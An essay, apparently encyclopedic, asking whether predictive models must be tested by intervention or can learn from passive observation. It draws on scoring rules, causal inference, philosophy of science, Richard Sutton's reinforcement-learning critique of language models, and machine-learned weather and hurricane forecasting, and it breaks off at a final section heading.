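# Whether a predictive model must be tested by acting, or can learn from observation alone

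## What the question asks

A predictive model uses the known facts of a case to estimate something unknown, such as tomorrow's rainfall, next month's copper price, or a patient's chance of returning to hospital within thirty days. People build such models mostly to help them make decisions. Statisticians, scientists and engineers have long disagreed about whether recorded data alone can make a model fit for that purpose, or whether someone must first act on its output and observe the results.

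A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, so anyone can check it against what happened that day. But a doctor who reads a high risk score acts on it by ordering a test, starting a drug or keeping the patient in overnight. If the patient then stays well, the file shows a high score followed by a good outcome, and no one can tell from the file whether the score was wrong or the treatment worked.

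### Fitting and scoring a model

A predictive model is a rule with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A small one might compute the chance of rain tomorrow from today's air pressure and humidity, with one parameter, or weight, for each. To fit it, a modeller takes past days with recorded inputs and outcomes (the training data) and adjusts the weights until the rule's outputs come as close as possible to what happened. A large neural network works on the same principle, but it has billions of weights and needs a more elaborate procedure for adjusting them.

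A close fit to the training data is weak evidence that a model will predict well, because a model with enough weights can reproduce every past day, accidents included, and still fail to predict the next one. In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes gives the example of the Ptolemaic astronomers, who kept adding epicycles (small circles riding on larger ones) to their Earth-centred system until it matched the sky. She argues that unlimited adjustment of this kind makes a model impossible to refute and hides its flaws. Modellers therefore hold back part of the record from the fitting and score the model on this test data. Where time matters, the test cases should come later than the training cases, since a forecaster has no future readings to work from.

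Success on new cases is better evidence, but a model can forecast well even when its basic assumptions are wrong. Oreskes also notes that the Ptolemaic system predicted the planets' positions more accurately than the Copernican one until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits many decades later.

The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The modeller averages the scores over many forecasts, and lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, also counted the squared difference for "no rain", which doubles every score. On his scale, ten actual forecasts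 scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart and gave 30% each time would have scored 0.42.

Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed. His has that property, and a line of algebra shows why. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but announces q. In the single-event form, the score she should expect is

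p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change the last term. The squared term is zero only when q = p, so she minimizes her expected score by announcing her real belief. If she believes 70%, announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while announcing 100% gives 0.30. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Computing it requires only the forecasts and the outcomes, so nobody needs to have acted on the forecasts.

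### Watching and intervening

Passive observation means recording what happens without changing it. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo thought that his own profession was mostly in this position, faced with natural experiments "which we merely watch as passive observers". Hoover and Juselius, in *Experiments, Passive Observation and Scenario Analysis*, contrast this with a controlled experiment, in which the experimenter varies one factor and holds the rest fixed. A passive observer has to let everything vary at once, record as much of it as possible, and account for the other factors statistically. They also point out that if an important factor never varied during the period on record, the record cannot show its effect.

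Choosing where to look still counts as passive observation. Astronomers tested Copernicus's theory by observing chosen stars at chosen times of year, looking for stellar parallax, the apparent shift in a star's position as the Earth travels round the Sun. (They found no shift, because the stars are much farther away than they had assumed.) Their choice of stars affected what they could learn but did nothing to the stars. Aiming an instrument well can help observers record rare events, but it can't produce conditions that never occur on their own.

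An intervention does change the thing studied. It sets a variable from outside, so that the variable's usual causes no longer decide its value. The standard illustration is a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the needle and also brings storms, so a falling needle is a good predictor of a storm. Pushing the needle down with a finger brings no storm at all. The usual notation for the difference is due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who first wrote Set(X = x) in 1993 and later changed it to do(X = x):

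- P(storm | low reading) is the chance of a storm on days when the needle happens to be low.
- P(storm | do(low reading)) is the chance of a storm when somebody has forced the needle down.

Suppose that storms come on 10% of all days and on 40% of days with a low barometer reading. Then P(storm | low reading) is 0.4, but P(storm | do(low reading)), the chance of a storm when someone sets the needle low by hand, is 0.1, the same as for all days. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) puts the chance of rain after someone sets the needle low at zero, but it should be the ordinary chance of rain, because moving the needle neither causes nor prevents rain.

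The barometer also shows that a model can score well even if it has the direction of causation wrong. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a work on learning causal structure from data, considers someone who has only a daily log of the weather and the barometer reading. The log shows that the two are correlated, but it fits equally well whether the weather moves the needle or the needle changes the weather. Moving the needle shows which is right. Two models that assumed opposite directions could still issue identical storm forecasts every day and earn identical Brier scores.

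Intervening is a stricter notion than acting on purpose. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the do-operation in a causal model sets a variable to a fixed value, replacing the rule that normally determines it, so that nothing else in the model influences it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who freely sets a barometer by hand, but checks the true air pressure first and sets the dial to match. Storms will still follow low readings, so the experiment will seem to show that the needle causes them. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes a drug to the patients who look sickest chooses deliberately, but their condition determines her choice. An intervention also doesn't need a person. A book that falls off a shelf and jolts the needle would count, because the fall is unrelated to the air pressure.

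The same distinction applies to models that take actions as an input. A world model predicts what happens next from the present state and, in many cases, an action, such as a robot arm pushing a block. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) give conditions under which such a prediction describes what would happen if the user chose the action. It does if the actions in the data were random, or if nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and the result, provided that the data include each action in each kind of state. Otherwise, the output is, in their words, "only a predictive conditional", a forecast of what tends to follow when people happen to act that way.

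### What "useful" means

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: it can match what the forecaster believes, match what then happens, or benefit people who use it to make decisions. Here, "useful" has the third meaning, so a model is useful if someone makes better decisions with it than without it.

For simple decisions this benefit is easy to calculate. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe a person who will lose an amount L if bad weather comes and can avoid the loss by paying C for precautions. The best policy is to pay whenever the forecast probability exceeds C/L. Suppose a fruit grower would lose 100 in a frost, can protect the crop for 10 a night, and faces 20 frosts in 100 nights. Knowing only that frost comes one night in five, the grower should protect the crop every night,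 at a total cost of 1,000. A perfect forecast would reduce the cost to 200. An imperfect forecast might give 50 nights a 2% chance of frost and the other 50 a 38% chance. The grower would then pay 500 to protect the crop on the riskier nights and lose 100 to the one frost on the other nights. The total of 600 is 400 less than the cost without a forecast, or half of the possible saving.

The same forecast is useless to a neighbour whose precautions cost 50 instead of 10. Both 2% and 38% are below the neighbour's threshold of 50%, so the forecast never changes what the neighbour does. A model's usefulness therefore depends on the decision it is used for.

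Palmer and Richardson also report a result that Murphy published in 1966. Averaging this kind of value over all ratios of cost to loss from 0 to 1 gives the Brier skill score, which is the Brier score measured against a forecast of the long-run frequency. For decisions of this form, a score computed from passive records therefore measures usefulness. This works because covering the trees does not alter the chance of frost, and the grower knows beforehand what covering them costs and saves. The doctor with the risk score can count on neither condition, because she treats the patient in order to change the predicted outcome, and she cannot tell from the score how much the treatment will change it.

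### Three claims in one

The statement that a model "has to be tested by acting" can mean any of three things. The learning claim is that a model must act in order to learn. The testing claim is that people should not trust a model until it has been tested by acting. The usefulness claim is that a model is worth nothing until it has been tested that way. A person can hold one of these claims without the others. A hospital might fit a dosing rule entirely to old files, which goes against the learning claim, and still insist on a trial before any doctor follows the rule. A robot might learn to push blocks by pushing them, and its makers might then check its predictions against recordings of other robots.

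Each claim also changes depending on who acts. The actor could be the model, the person using it, or the people whose actions are recorded in the data.

For learning, the answer depends heavily on whose actions count. On a strict reading, the model itself has to act, as the robot does. On a looser reading, it is enough that users act on the model's output and the results come back as new training data, as when a hospital refits a risk score after a year of use. If the actions of people recorded in the data also count, a model fitted to driving logs has learned from action even though it never drove, and few models outside fields such as weather and astronomy would fail the requirement. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about such a model and still disagree about whether it learned "from observation alone".

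How to test a model by acting depends on what the model is for. A model that steers a car or places trades acts for itself, so testing it by action means letting it steer or trade. A risk score has no effect until a doctor reads it, so the corresponding test compares patients whose doctors had the score with patients whose doctors did not. Past records may also include people who did what the model would now recommend. Whether those cases can replace a trial depends on how closely they resemble interventions in the strict sense. The example of the experimenter who checks the pressure before setting the dial shows why they may not be an adequate substitute.

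In one sense, the usefulness claim is true but nearly trivial, since a forecast that nobody consults improves no decision. Murphy's remark that "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value" implies no more than this. A model can still be useful the first time anyone acts on it, as when a governor orders an evacuation because of a good hurricane forecast and saves lives. The disputed version is that a model has no worth for a decision until earlier action has proved it. A hard case for that version is the US Department of Energy's forecast of radioactive releases from the proposed Yucca Mountain waste repository ten thousand years from now. Oreskes sees very little scientific value in a forecast that nobody can compare with events, but she allows that a high predicted release might lead to a change in the design or even stop the project. No one alive will find out whether such a change would be an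 improvement.

People take three positions on this question. Some hold that action is required, because a model remains a conjecture about what would happen if someone acted, however much data it has learned from, and only acting can check it. Others hold that observation is enough, and point to fields where scientists predict well without intervening in what they study and test their predictions against events as they occur. A third group holds that it depends on the decision, especially on whether acting on the prediction changes the thing predicted and whether existing records already show what such an action does.

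## The case that a model must be tested by acting

Long before computer models existed, philosophers argued that knowledge must be tested by acting. Their arguments were about knowledge in general, so they need some adjustment to apply to predictive models.

### Knowing as a kind of doing

In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), the American philosopher John Dewey attacked what he called the "spectator theory of knowledge". This theory treats knowing as like seeing, where the object affects the eye but looking does nothing to the object. Dewey thought that philosophers since the Greeks had taken this picture for granted, and that experimental science had shown it to be wrong. A chemist studies a substance by heating it, dissolving it or passing a current through it, and learns how the changes she makes are connected with the changes that follow. For Dewey, an idea is a plan for doing something,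 and people test it by carrying out the plan. On this view, a model that has only been fitted to past records has not yet been tested.

Astronomy is a difficult case for Dewey because astronomers cannot alter the stars. He granted this, but replied that they alter the conditions under which they observe the stars, by using lenses and prisms and by observing from different places at different times. He thought this was in principle the same procedure as altering the thing observed. But pointing a spectroscope at a star changes only what the astronomer records, so it is still passive observation. If Dewey counts this as acting, he has no grounds to object to a model that learned from well-chosen records.

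Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983) argues that physicists are entitled to believe in things too small to see when they can use them as tools. His example is an experiment at Stanford, where physicists were looking for quarks, which carry a fraction of an electron's charge, on a cold ball of niobium. They changed the ball's charge by spraying it with electrons or with positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real", because the spraying would not have worked unless the physicists were right about some of what the particles do. Other laboratories never confirmed the quarks, but that did not weaken the case for the electrons.

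Hacking's argument supports less than his slogan suggests. He defended belief in entities, not in theories, because physicists who disagree about what an electron is can still use the same electron gun. A working device is therefore good evidence for the few causal facts its builders relied on, but much weaker evidence for the rest of their model. In *Extragalactic Reality* (1989), Hacking discussed gravitational lenses, which are massive objects, such as galaxies, that bend the light of whatever lies behind them. Nobody can use one as a tool on something else, so he accepted that astronomers lack this reason to believe in them.

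### Whether causes need agents

Some philosophers connect the meaning of "cause" with acting. In *Causation as a Secondary Quality*, Peter Menzies and Huw Price (1993) proposed that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Their theory correctly implies that a falling barometer needle doesn't cause a storm, because pushing the needle down wouldn't produce one. If they are right, a causal model describes which actions would work, and the most direct way to test it is to try some of them.

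Critics object that "bringing about" already means "causing", which would make the definition circular. Menzies and Price answer that people learn what bringing something about is by acting, before they have any general idea of cause. They compare this to learning colours by seeing them rather than from a definition. A harder objection concerns causes that no agent can control. Friction between plates of the Earth's crust caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, and nobody can move the plates. Menzies and Price reply that people can manipulate similar situations, such as a seismologist's model of a fault. But somebody then has to judge, without moving the plates, whether the model resembles the real fault in the respects that matter to its causes.

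In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), Michael Dummett imagined people as a kind of intelligent tree, able to observe but never to act. He was inclined to think that the trees could have some concept of cause, though not quite the human one, and that they would still notice that causation runs from earlier to later. Philosophers nevertheless sometimes cite the trees as if they showed that a pure observer could have no idea of causes. Dummett did hold that human beings could have arrived at their causal beliefs only by starting from cases in which the cause was their own voluntary action. So he supports the acting side on how people came to have causal knowledge, but not on whether an observer could have any.

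In *Making Things Happen*, James Woodward (2003) kept the link between causes and interventions but dropped the requirement of an agent. He held that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X, but no person has to make it, so a book that jolts a barometer needle would count. It doesn't even have to be something anyone could do. The Moon causes the tides, and Newton's theory implies that doubling the Moon's distance from Earth would reduce its tidal pull to an eighth.

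Woodward separates what a causal claim means from how people find out whether it is true. The claim that the Moon causes the tides means that the tides would change if something moved the Moon, but people have evidence for it without moving the Moon. A defender of testing by acting can fairly answer that some of that evidence came from experiments, since physicists trust Newton's laws partly because they have swung pendulums and dropped weights. That makes acting important to physics as a whole, but it does not mean that each new model needs its own trial.

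### Sutton on ground truth

The computer scientist Richard Sutton has made the best-known recent case for acting. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. He criticises large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in texts that people have written. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that a network must build a model of the world to predict so much text. Sutton disagreed, saying that the networks "have the ability to predict what a person would say", whereas a model of the world would predict what will happen.

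Sutton's argument depends on ground truth, the actual answer to check a guess against. A program that acts can predict the result of its action, compare the prediction with what happens and correct itself. According to Sutton, a language model in conversation gets no such correction. It has no goal, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong, and it does not adjust its weights when the other person says something unexpected. He also rejected the common view that a language model provides a good prior, or starting point, for later learning. He argued that a prior is a first guess about the truth, so without ground truth there is nothing for the guess to be about.

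Patel objected that predicting the next token already means making a prediction and learning from the surprise. This is correct during training, when there is a ground truth, though it is a truth about texts. The text fixes the next word, and the network cannot influence it. The training procedure penalizes the network by −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to that word. The penalty is 1.61 if the network gave the word a 20% chance and 0.22 if it gave it 80%. This is a proper scoring rule, like Brier's.

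How much such a truth reveals about the world depends on the text. The next word of a novel depends on the novelist, but some text records physical facts, such as a printed table of tides, whose figures depend on the sea. One reader of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the training data contain more than human dialogue, and another asked who had written the rest if not fallible people. But a barometer reading that a person wrote down still gives the air pressure, if the person copied it correctly.

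Sutton gave Patel a different answer: "The next token is what they should say, what the actions should be." In a conversation the model's words are its actions, and he wanted a prediction of how the world will respond to them. The training data for language models also contains plenty of replies, but to things that other people chose to say. Suppose that in transcripts of quarrels an angry answer usually follows the words "calm down". A model can learn to predict the anger very well. But people mostly say "calm down" to someone who already sounds angry, and a transcript leaves out the tone of voice. The model therefore learns P(anger | "calm down"), while a speaker deciding what to say needs P(anger | do("calm down")).

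This is the strongest part of Sutton's case, and he could have made it stronger. A program that chooses its own remarks chooses them from its inputs, and its owner can store all of those inputs. If the owner does, nothing unrecorded can have influenced both the remark and the reply. Kori and Russo set this as one of the conditions for interpreting a prediction as the effect of an action. A model that learns from other people's choices rarely has a complete record of their reasons.

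Sutton's argument requires a model's predictions to be compared with later events, but it doesn't show that every model has to act. Later in the interview, he described knowledge as being about what will happen after some action, or about "which events will follow other events". Predictions of the second sort have a ground truth whether or not anyone acts. A weather forecaster predicts, sees what happens and corrects the model without affecting the weather. An action is needed only to test a prediction about that action's result, and even then someone else may already have taken it.

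### Experience and its limits

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, also argue that imitation limits what a model can learn. They imagine a program that learned to reason from the people of its time. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, a thousand years ago in terms of God, and three hundred years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. Each advance, they argue, required hypotheses, experiments and results, and a program without such contact with the world would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

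Silver and Sutton make the same point about the rewards that guide learning. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, before anyone bakes the cake. A program that learns from the expert's verdicts can't discover a good recipe that the expert would have rejected, but it can if it learns from what people say after eating the cake. Silver and Sutton call this feedback a grounded reward, and a health assistant could get one from its user's resting heart rate or hours of sleep. They also want the program to have a world model and to keep correcting it using the results of its actions.

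The cake example is a good argument for judging advice by its results. The history is weaker support for testing by acting, because much of the evidence for Newton's mechanics came from the motions of planets and moons, which astronomers could only watch. Silver and Sutton also use "experience" to cover more than intervention. One of their examples is a scientific agent that monitors environmental sensors or operates a telescope, which are both passive observation.

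Their best worked example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is impressive evidence for learning by trial, but the checker applies fixed rules that its designers already know, whereas the way a patient or a market responds has to be discovered. When Patel brought up mathematics, Sutton himself made this distinction, saying that mathematics is closer to computation and that "The empirical world has to be learned."

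Sutton repeated and extended the case in 2026 in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview with him and his former student. They defend what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. They argue that any model is therefore a rough approximation, and that an agent has to keep adjusting its model to the part of the world it encounters. They distrust hand-built simulators for the same reason. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that their engineers must keep finding and fixing places where the simulator differs from real roads, and he asked why the program shouldn't do that itself.

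That is a good reason to keep checking a model after its release, but it is less clearly a reason for the model to act. A changing climate also makes old weather models less accurate, and forecasters correct them with new observations. Sutton also expects people to copy a trained robot instead of training each new one from scratch. The copy will start with information about the results of actions it never took. So even on his account, a model can be useful without having acted, if it is accurate. Past trials are evidence of whether it is accurate, and that evidence can apply to the copy as much as to the original.

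At a conference in Shanghai in July, Sutton said that he keeps the word "model" for something that can answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" (Hu 胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*). Someone who takes the job finds out how happy she is in it, but not how happy she would have been if she had turned it down, so acting once doesn't show her what difference the choice made. Learning that requires many comparable cases in which some people chose one way and some the other, for reasons that don't also affect the results.

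In another 2026 speech, Sutton said that discovery requires evaluation, which a model can have without acting on the world. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means producing different options, testing them, and keeping what works. He said that ordinary generative AI lacks the evaluation, but he named several systems as capable of true discovery, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold did no experiments itself. It learned from structures that laboratories had already worked out by experiment, and its best-known test compared its predictions with new structures that its developers had not seen.

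After the interview, Patel wrote *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), in which he accepts much of Sutton's criticism, including that language models do not keep learning on the job. But he denies that imitation and reinforcement learning are opposites. He describes next-token prediction as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token. More importantly, he argues that imitation makes later learning from results possible. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and write working applications, but a network that had not first learned by imitation would almost never have produced a correct answer to reward.

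Patel's argument is a strong reply to Sutton's claim that a language model cannot be a prior. If a model learns faster from results because it was first trained on human text, then it learned something about those results from the text. By 2026 Sutton was saying that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that he objects to models that stop learning once people start to use them. Patel's argument doesn't show that reading is enough, though, because his own examples needed a second stage in which the model tried things and something checked the results.

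### Gwern's superset argument

Another argument for acting concerns how well a system can perform. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, compares a Tool AI, which only answers questions or makes predictions, with an Agent AI, which can also take actions. He offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that the agent is at least as good:

- An agent can do everything that a tool can do, because it can choose to take no action except to report its predictions.
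- Where acting doesn't help, the agent can therefore behave like the tool and do equally well.
- Where acting does help, the agent can do better.

The agent can do everything the tool can and more, so the best behaviour available to it cannot give a worse result than the best available to the tool. But the agent still has to find a good behaviour, so Gwern adds that it must have enough data to learn to stop acting where acting is useless, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the drawbacks.

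The proviso matters in practice. Suppose an agent gives up 50 units to try a new action that has an even chance of being worth 1 unit a day. The expected gain is 0.5 units a day, so the trial breaks even only after 100 days. If the job lasts 60 days, the agent should expect to finish 20 units behind a tool that never tried the action. A sensible agent that knew these figures would skip the trial, but an agent that is still learning may not know them. In medicine, a trial may injure a patient, and no later gain makes up for that. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, may need much more computation to train, and do not always make better use of their data.

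He also argues that an agent can choose what to learn from. Records of experts at work contain few disasters, because experts avoid them, so a model trained on those records may fail badly when one occurs. A dataset of random robot-arm movements, on the other hand, may not contain a single successful grip, but an arm that tries its best movement so far and then improves on it will eventually succeed.

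But many of the "actions" on his list don't affect the outside world. A passive observer can also decide which part of an image to examine, how long to compute and which stored examples to study next. His other examples often show that somebody had to act, but not that the model had to. Recordings of a person guiding the arm, for instance, would contain the missing grips. He also says that a program would learn much more about the board game Go from positions in human games than from random ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from human games, which Gwern says brought it to professional level, and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

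AlphaGo is good evidence that acting can improve a model a great deal, at least where the rules are known and losing a game does no harm. Gwern's superset argument does not support a stronger conclusion. It says that an agent can always match or exceed a tool, but the two could still be equal, and the tool could be very useful even when the agent is better. The imperfect frost forecast saved the fruit grower 400 over 100 nights without any experiments on the air in the orchard. A forecaster who could also run such experiments might have saved the grower more.

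## The case that observation is enough

A forecaster who cannot experiment may still predict very well. Astronomers have predicted events in the sky for more than two thousand years, and for nearly all of that time they had no way to move the objects they studied.

### Predicting the sky

Babylonian astronomers recorded eclipses for centuries and noticed that they recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days. They could use this cycle to work out when an eclipse was possible without a mechanical theory of the Sun and Moon.

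Newton's theory of gravity allowed much riskier predictions. By the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated path, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. Le Verrier later tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit also differs slightly from the one Newton's theory predicts, and proposed another planet, Vulcan, closer to the Sun. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades but never found it, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

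These cases are good evidence against the view that a model remains a conjecture until someone acts on it. Observers confirmed one of Le Verrier's predictions and rejected the other without being able to influence either result.

In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, the small moon of an asteroid, to see whether a collision could deflect such a body. Astronomers knew from centuries of watching orbits how any given change in speed would alter the moon's path. But the change in speed depended on how much rock the impact would throw off, which no telescope had recorded. The impact changed the moon's orbital period by about 32 minutes, and NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success.

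### How a model learns the weather

Weather is harder to predict than orbits because small differences in the atmosphere's present state grow into large ones within days or weeks. Since the 1950s, forecasters have relied mainly on physics-based models, which divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve the equations of fluid motion and heat for each box. A learned model replaces those equations with a neural network.

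Most learned models start from ERA5, a reanalysis produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining measurements from stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites with a physics-based model that fills the gaps.

FourCastNet, an early learned model, is simple enough to follow step by step. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, describe how they trained it. ERA5 gives the state of the atmosphere at points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator. FourCastNet uses 20 variables, such as temperature, wind and pressure, so one snapshot of the world holds about 20 million numbers. If x(t) is the snapshot at time t, the network computes the next one:

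x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights. During training the network receives a snapshot from, say, noon on a day in 1987 and produces its version of 6 p.m. The training procedure compares that with the reanalysis for 6 p.m. and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It does this over and over with snapshots from 1979 to 2015. To forecast ten days ahead, the user feeds each output back in as the next input until the network has taken 40 steps. Errors build up along the way, so the last stage of training covers two steps in a row.

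A model's forecasts depend partly on its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose a storm's central pressure tomorrow is equally likely to be 960 or 1,000 hectopascals (hPa), where lower means stronger. A network that minimizes squared error will forecast the average, 980 hPa, though neither possible storm has that pressure. This is one reason many learned models forecast storms that are too weak.

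Newer models therefore produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ from one another, and many of them train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If X and X′ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble and y is the outcome, then

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where E means the average. The first term penalizes distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. In the storm example, an ensemble with every forecast at 980 scores 20 whichever outcome occurs. An ensemble with half its forecasts at 960 and half at 1,000 scores 20 − 10 = 10, which is better. For a yes-or-no event the formula reduces to Brier's squared difference.

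Modellers then test the network on years left out of its training data. In one such test in 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's leading physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it took under a minute to produce a ten-day forecast. A year later GenCast, which produces ensembles, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures. Better models have since replaced both.

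### Scores in 2025 and 2026

ECMWF now runs its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), it entered regular service on 25 February 2025, after a trial that had produced forecasts four times a day since October 2023. An ensemble version with 51 forecasts followed on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS has 5 to 15% smaller errors than the physics-based model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain, AIFS gains up to a day of lead time, so its four-day forecast can be about as good as the physics-based model's three-day forecast. ECMWF still considers the physics-based model indispensable, partly because its grid is finer, at 9 km compared with 31 km for AIFS.

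Hurricanes provide a more public test. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) measures the distance between a storm's forecast position and its actual one, then compares that error with the error of a crude baseline, which uses only the storm's recent motion and the habits of past storms:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the NHC's forecasters a skill of 72% two days ahead for the 2025 Atlantic season, which means that their average error was 28% of the baseline's. Of the models compared, only Google DeepMind's did better than the forecasters from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and only slightly. The forecasters could consult learned models that season, so their scores already include some of the benefit of those models.

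Cangialosi and Martinez are also co-authors of Google's paper on the model. This matters less than it would if scoring relied on opinion, because the NHC archives every forecast and others can recalculate the scores. The model has also kept its lead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September the DeepMind model had smaller track errors than the official forecasts and every other publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. A month later, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model forecast a track towards the Panhandle from the start, while physics-based models first forecast one towards Louisiana.

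Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes the current system, which learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. It produces 1,000 possible futures for each cyclone. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required much finer detail than the system's 28 km grid, and Google's researchers do not fully understand how it does this so well.

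Researchers outside Google have found a similar lead in tracking. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three learned models on 178 cyclones. For each storm, they converted the ensemble's positions into a probability map and measured how much probability fell where the storm went. FGN, a Google model, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But it underestimated the strongest winds, and its ensembles did not reflect its uncertainty accurately. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the first AIFS model tracked the 2025 storms very well but showed "no skill whatsoever" in forecasting their intensity.

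### Why the forecaster need not act

These weather models can learn from records alone mainly because the weather does not respond to the forecast. The hospital's files mix the effects of the patient's illness with those of the doctor's treatment, but the ERA5 records contain no such interventions. They therefore have no behaviour policy, the rule by which people choose the actions in a dataset, so people's reasons for acting cannot mislead the model.

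Forecasters also get new weather to test a model against every day. A model that runs four times a day makes 1,460 global forecasts a year. These provide fewer independent tests, because one misjudged weather system can spoil several runs in a row, but a season is usually long enough to expose a bad model. The NHC tested learned models this way before relying on them. Its science officer, Wallace Hogsett, told the National Weather Service that the centre and its partners first did "thorough verification and testing" of any such tool. For a hurricane forecast, this means comparing predictions with storms, which the NHC can do without basing an evacuation on the predictions.

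The same forecast can also serve a fruit grower, an airline and a mayor. Each already knows what covering trees, cancelling flights or closing schools will do, so the model only has to predict the weather. But a forecast of what clouds will do on their own does not show whether seeding them will produce rain, because seeding is meant to change the weather.

### What the physics contributes

A critic can reply that the weather models learned from more than observation. To make a reanalysis, ECMWF repeatedly runs a short physics-based forecast and corrects it with measurements. In the simplest case, with one temperature and one thermometer, the corrected value is

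forecast + K × (measurement − forecast), where K = F / (F + R).

F is the typical squared error of the forecast, and R is the thermometer's. If the forecast is 10 °C, the thermometer reads 12 °C, and F and R are equal, K is ½ and the reanalysis records 11 °C. If the thermometer is less reliable and R is three times F, the reanalysis records 10.5 °C. Far out at sea, where there may be no measurement nearby, the recorded value comes mostly from the physics.

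Some of that physics came from experiments. Joseph Black measured the heat that water absorbs as it boils, and John Tyndall passed heat through tubes of gas to find out which gases absorb it. A network trained on ERA5 benefits from their work even though it has no physical equations built in. Dan Brown of the NHC similarly told AFP that physics-based models produced the baseline on which the learned models were trained (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times).

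This dependence continues after training, because each AIFS forecast begins from ECMWF's latest analysis, its best estimate of the current weather, produced in much the same way as a reanalysis. ECMWF therefore had to adapt AIFS when it upgraded the physics-based system in 2026. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the adapted version had some worse temperature scores than the old one when each started from its own analysis. But when both started from the new analysis, the adapted version, which had trained on some of the new data, did better. Adjusting to the upgrade required more records, but the model did not have to act.

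Researchers can partly test how much the physics contributes by leaving it out. In *GraphDOP* (2024), Mihai Alexe and colleagues at ECMWF trained a network directly on measurements, without a reanalysis or a physics-based model, and it made skilful forecasts of surface temperature up to five days ahead. That is well short of the best systems, but it is good evidence that a network can learn some of the atmosphere's behaviour from observations. The instruments still needed calibration, which involves experiments, so every forecast depends on human action at some point in its history. But if calibration is enough to count as testing a model by acting, nearly every model meets that requirement, and it gives no reason to demand a separate trial of each new one.

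### Storms missing from the record

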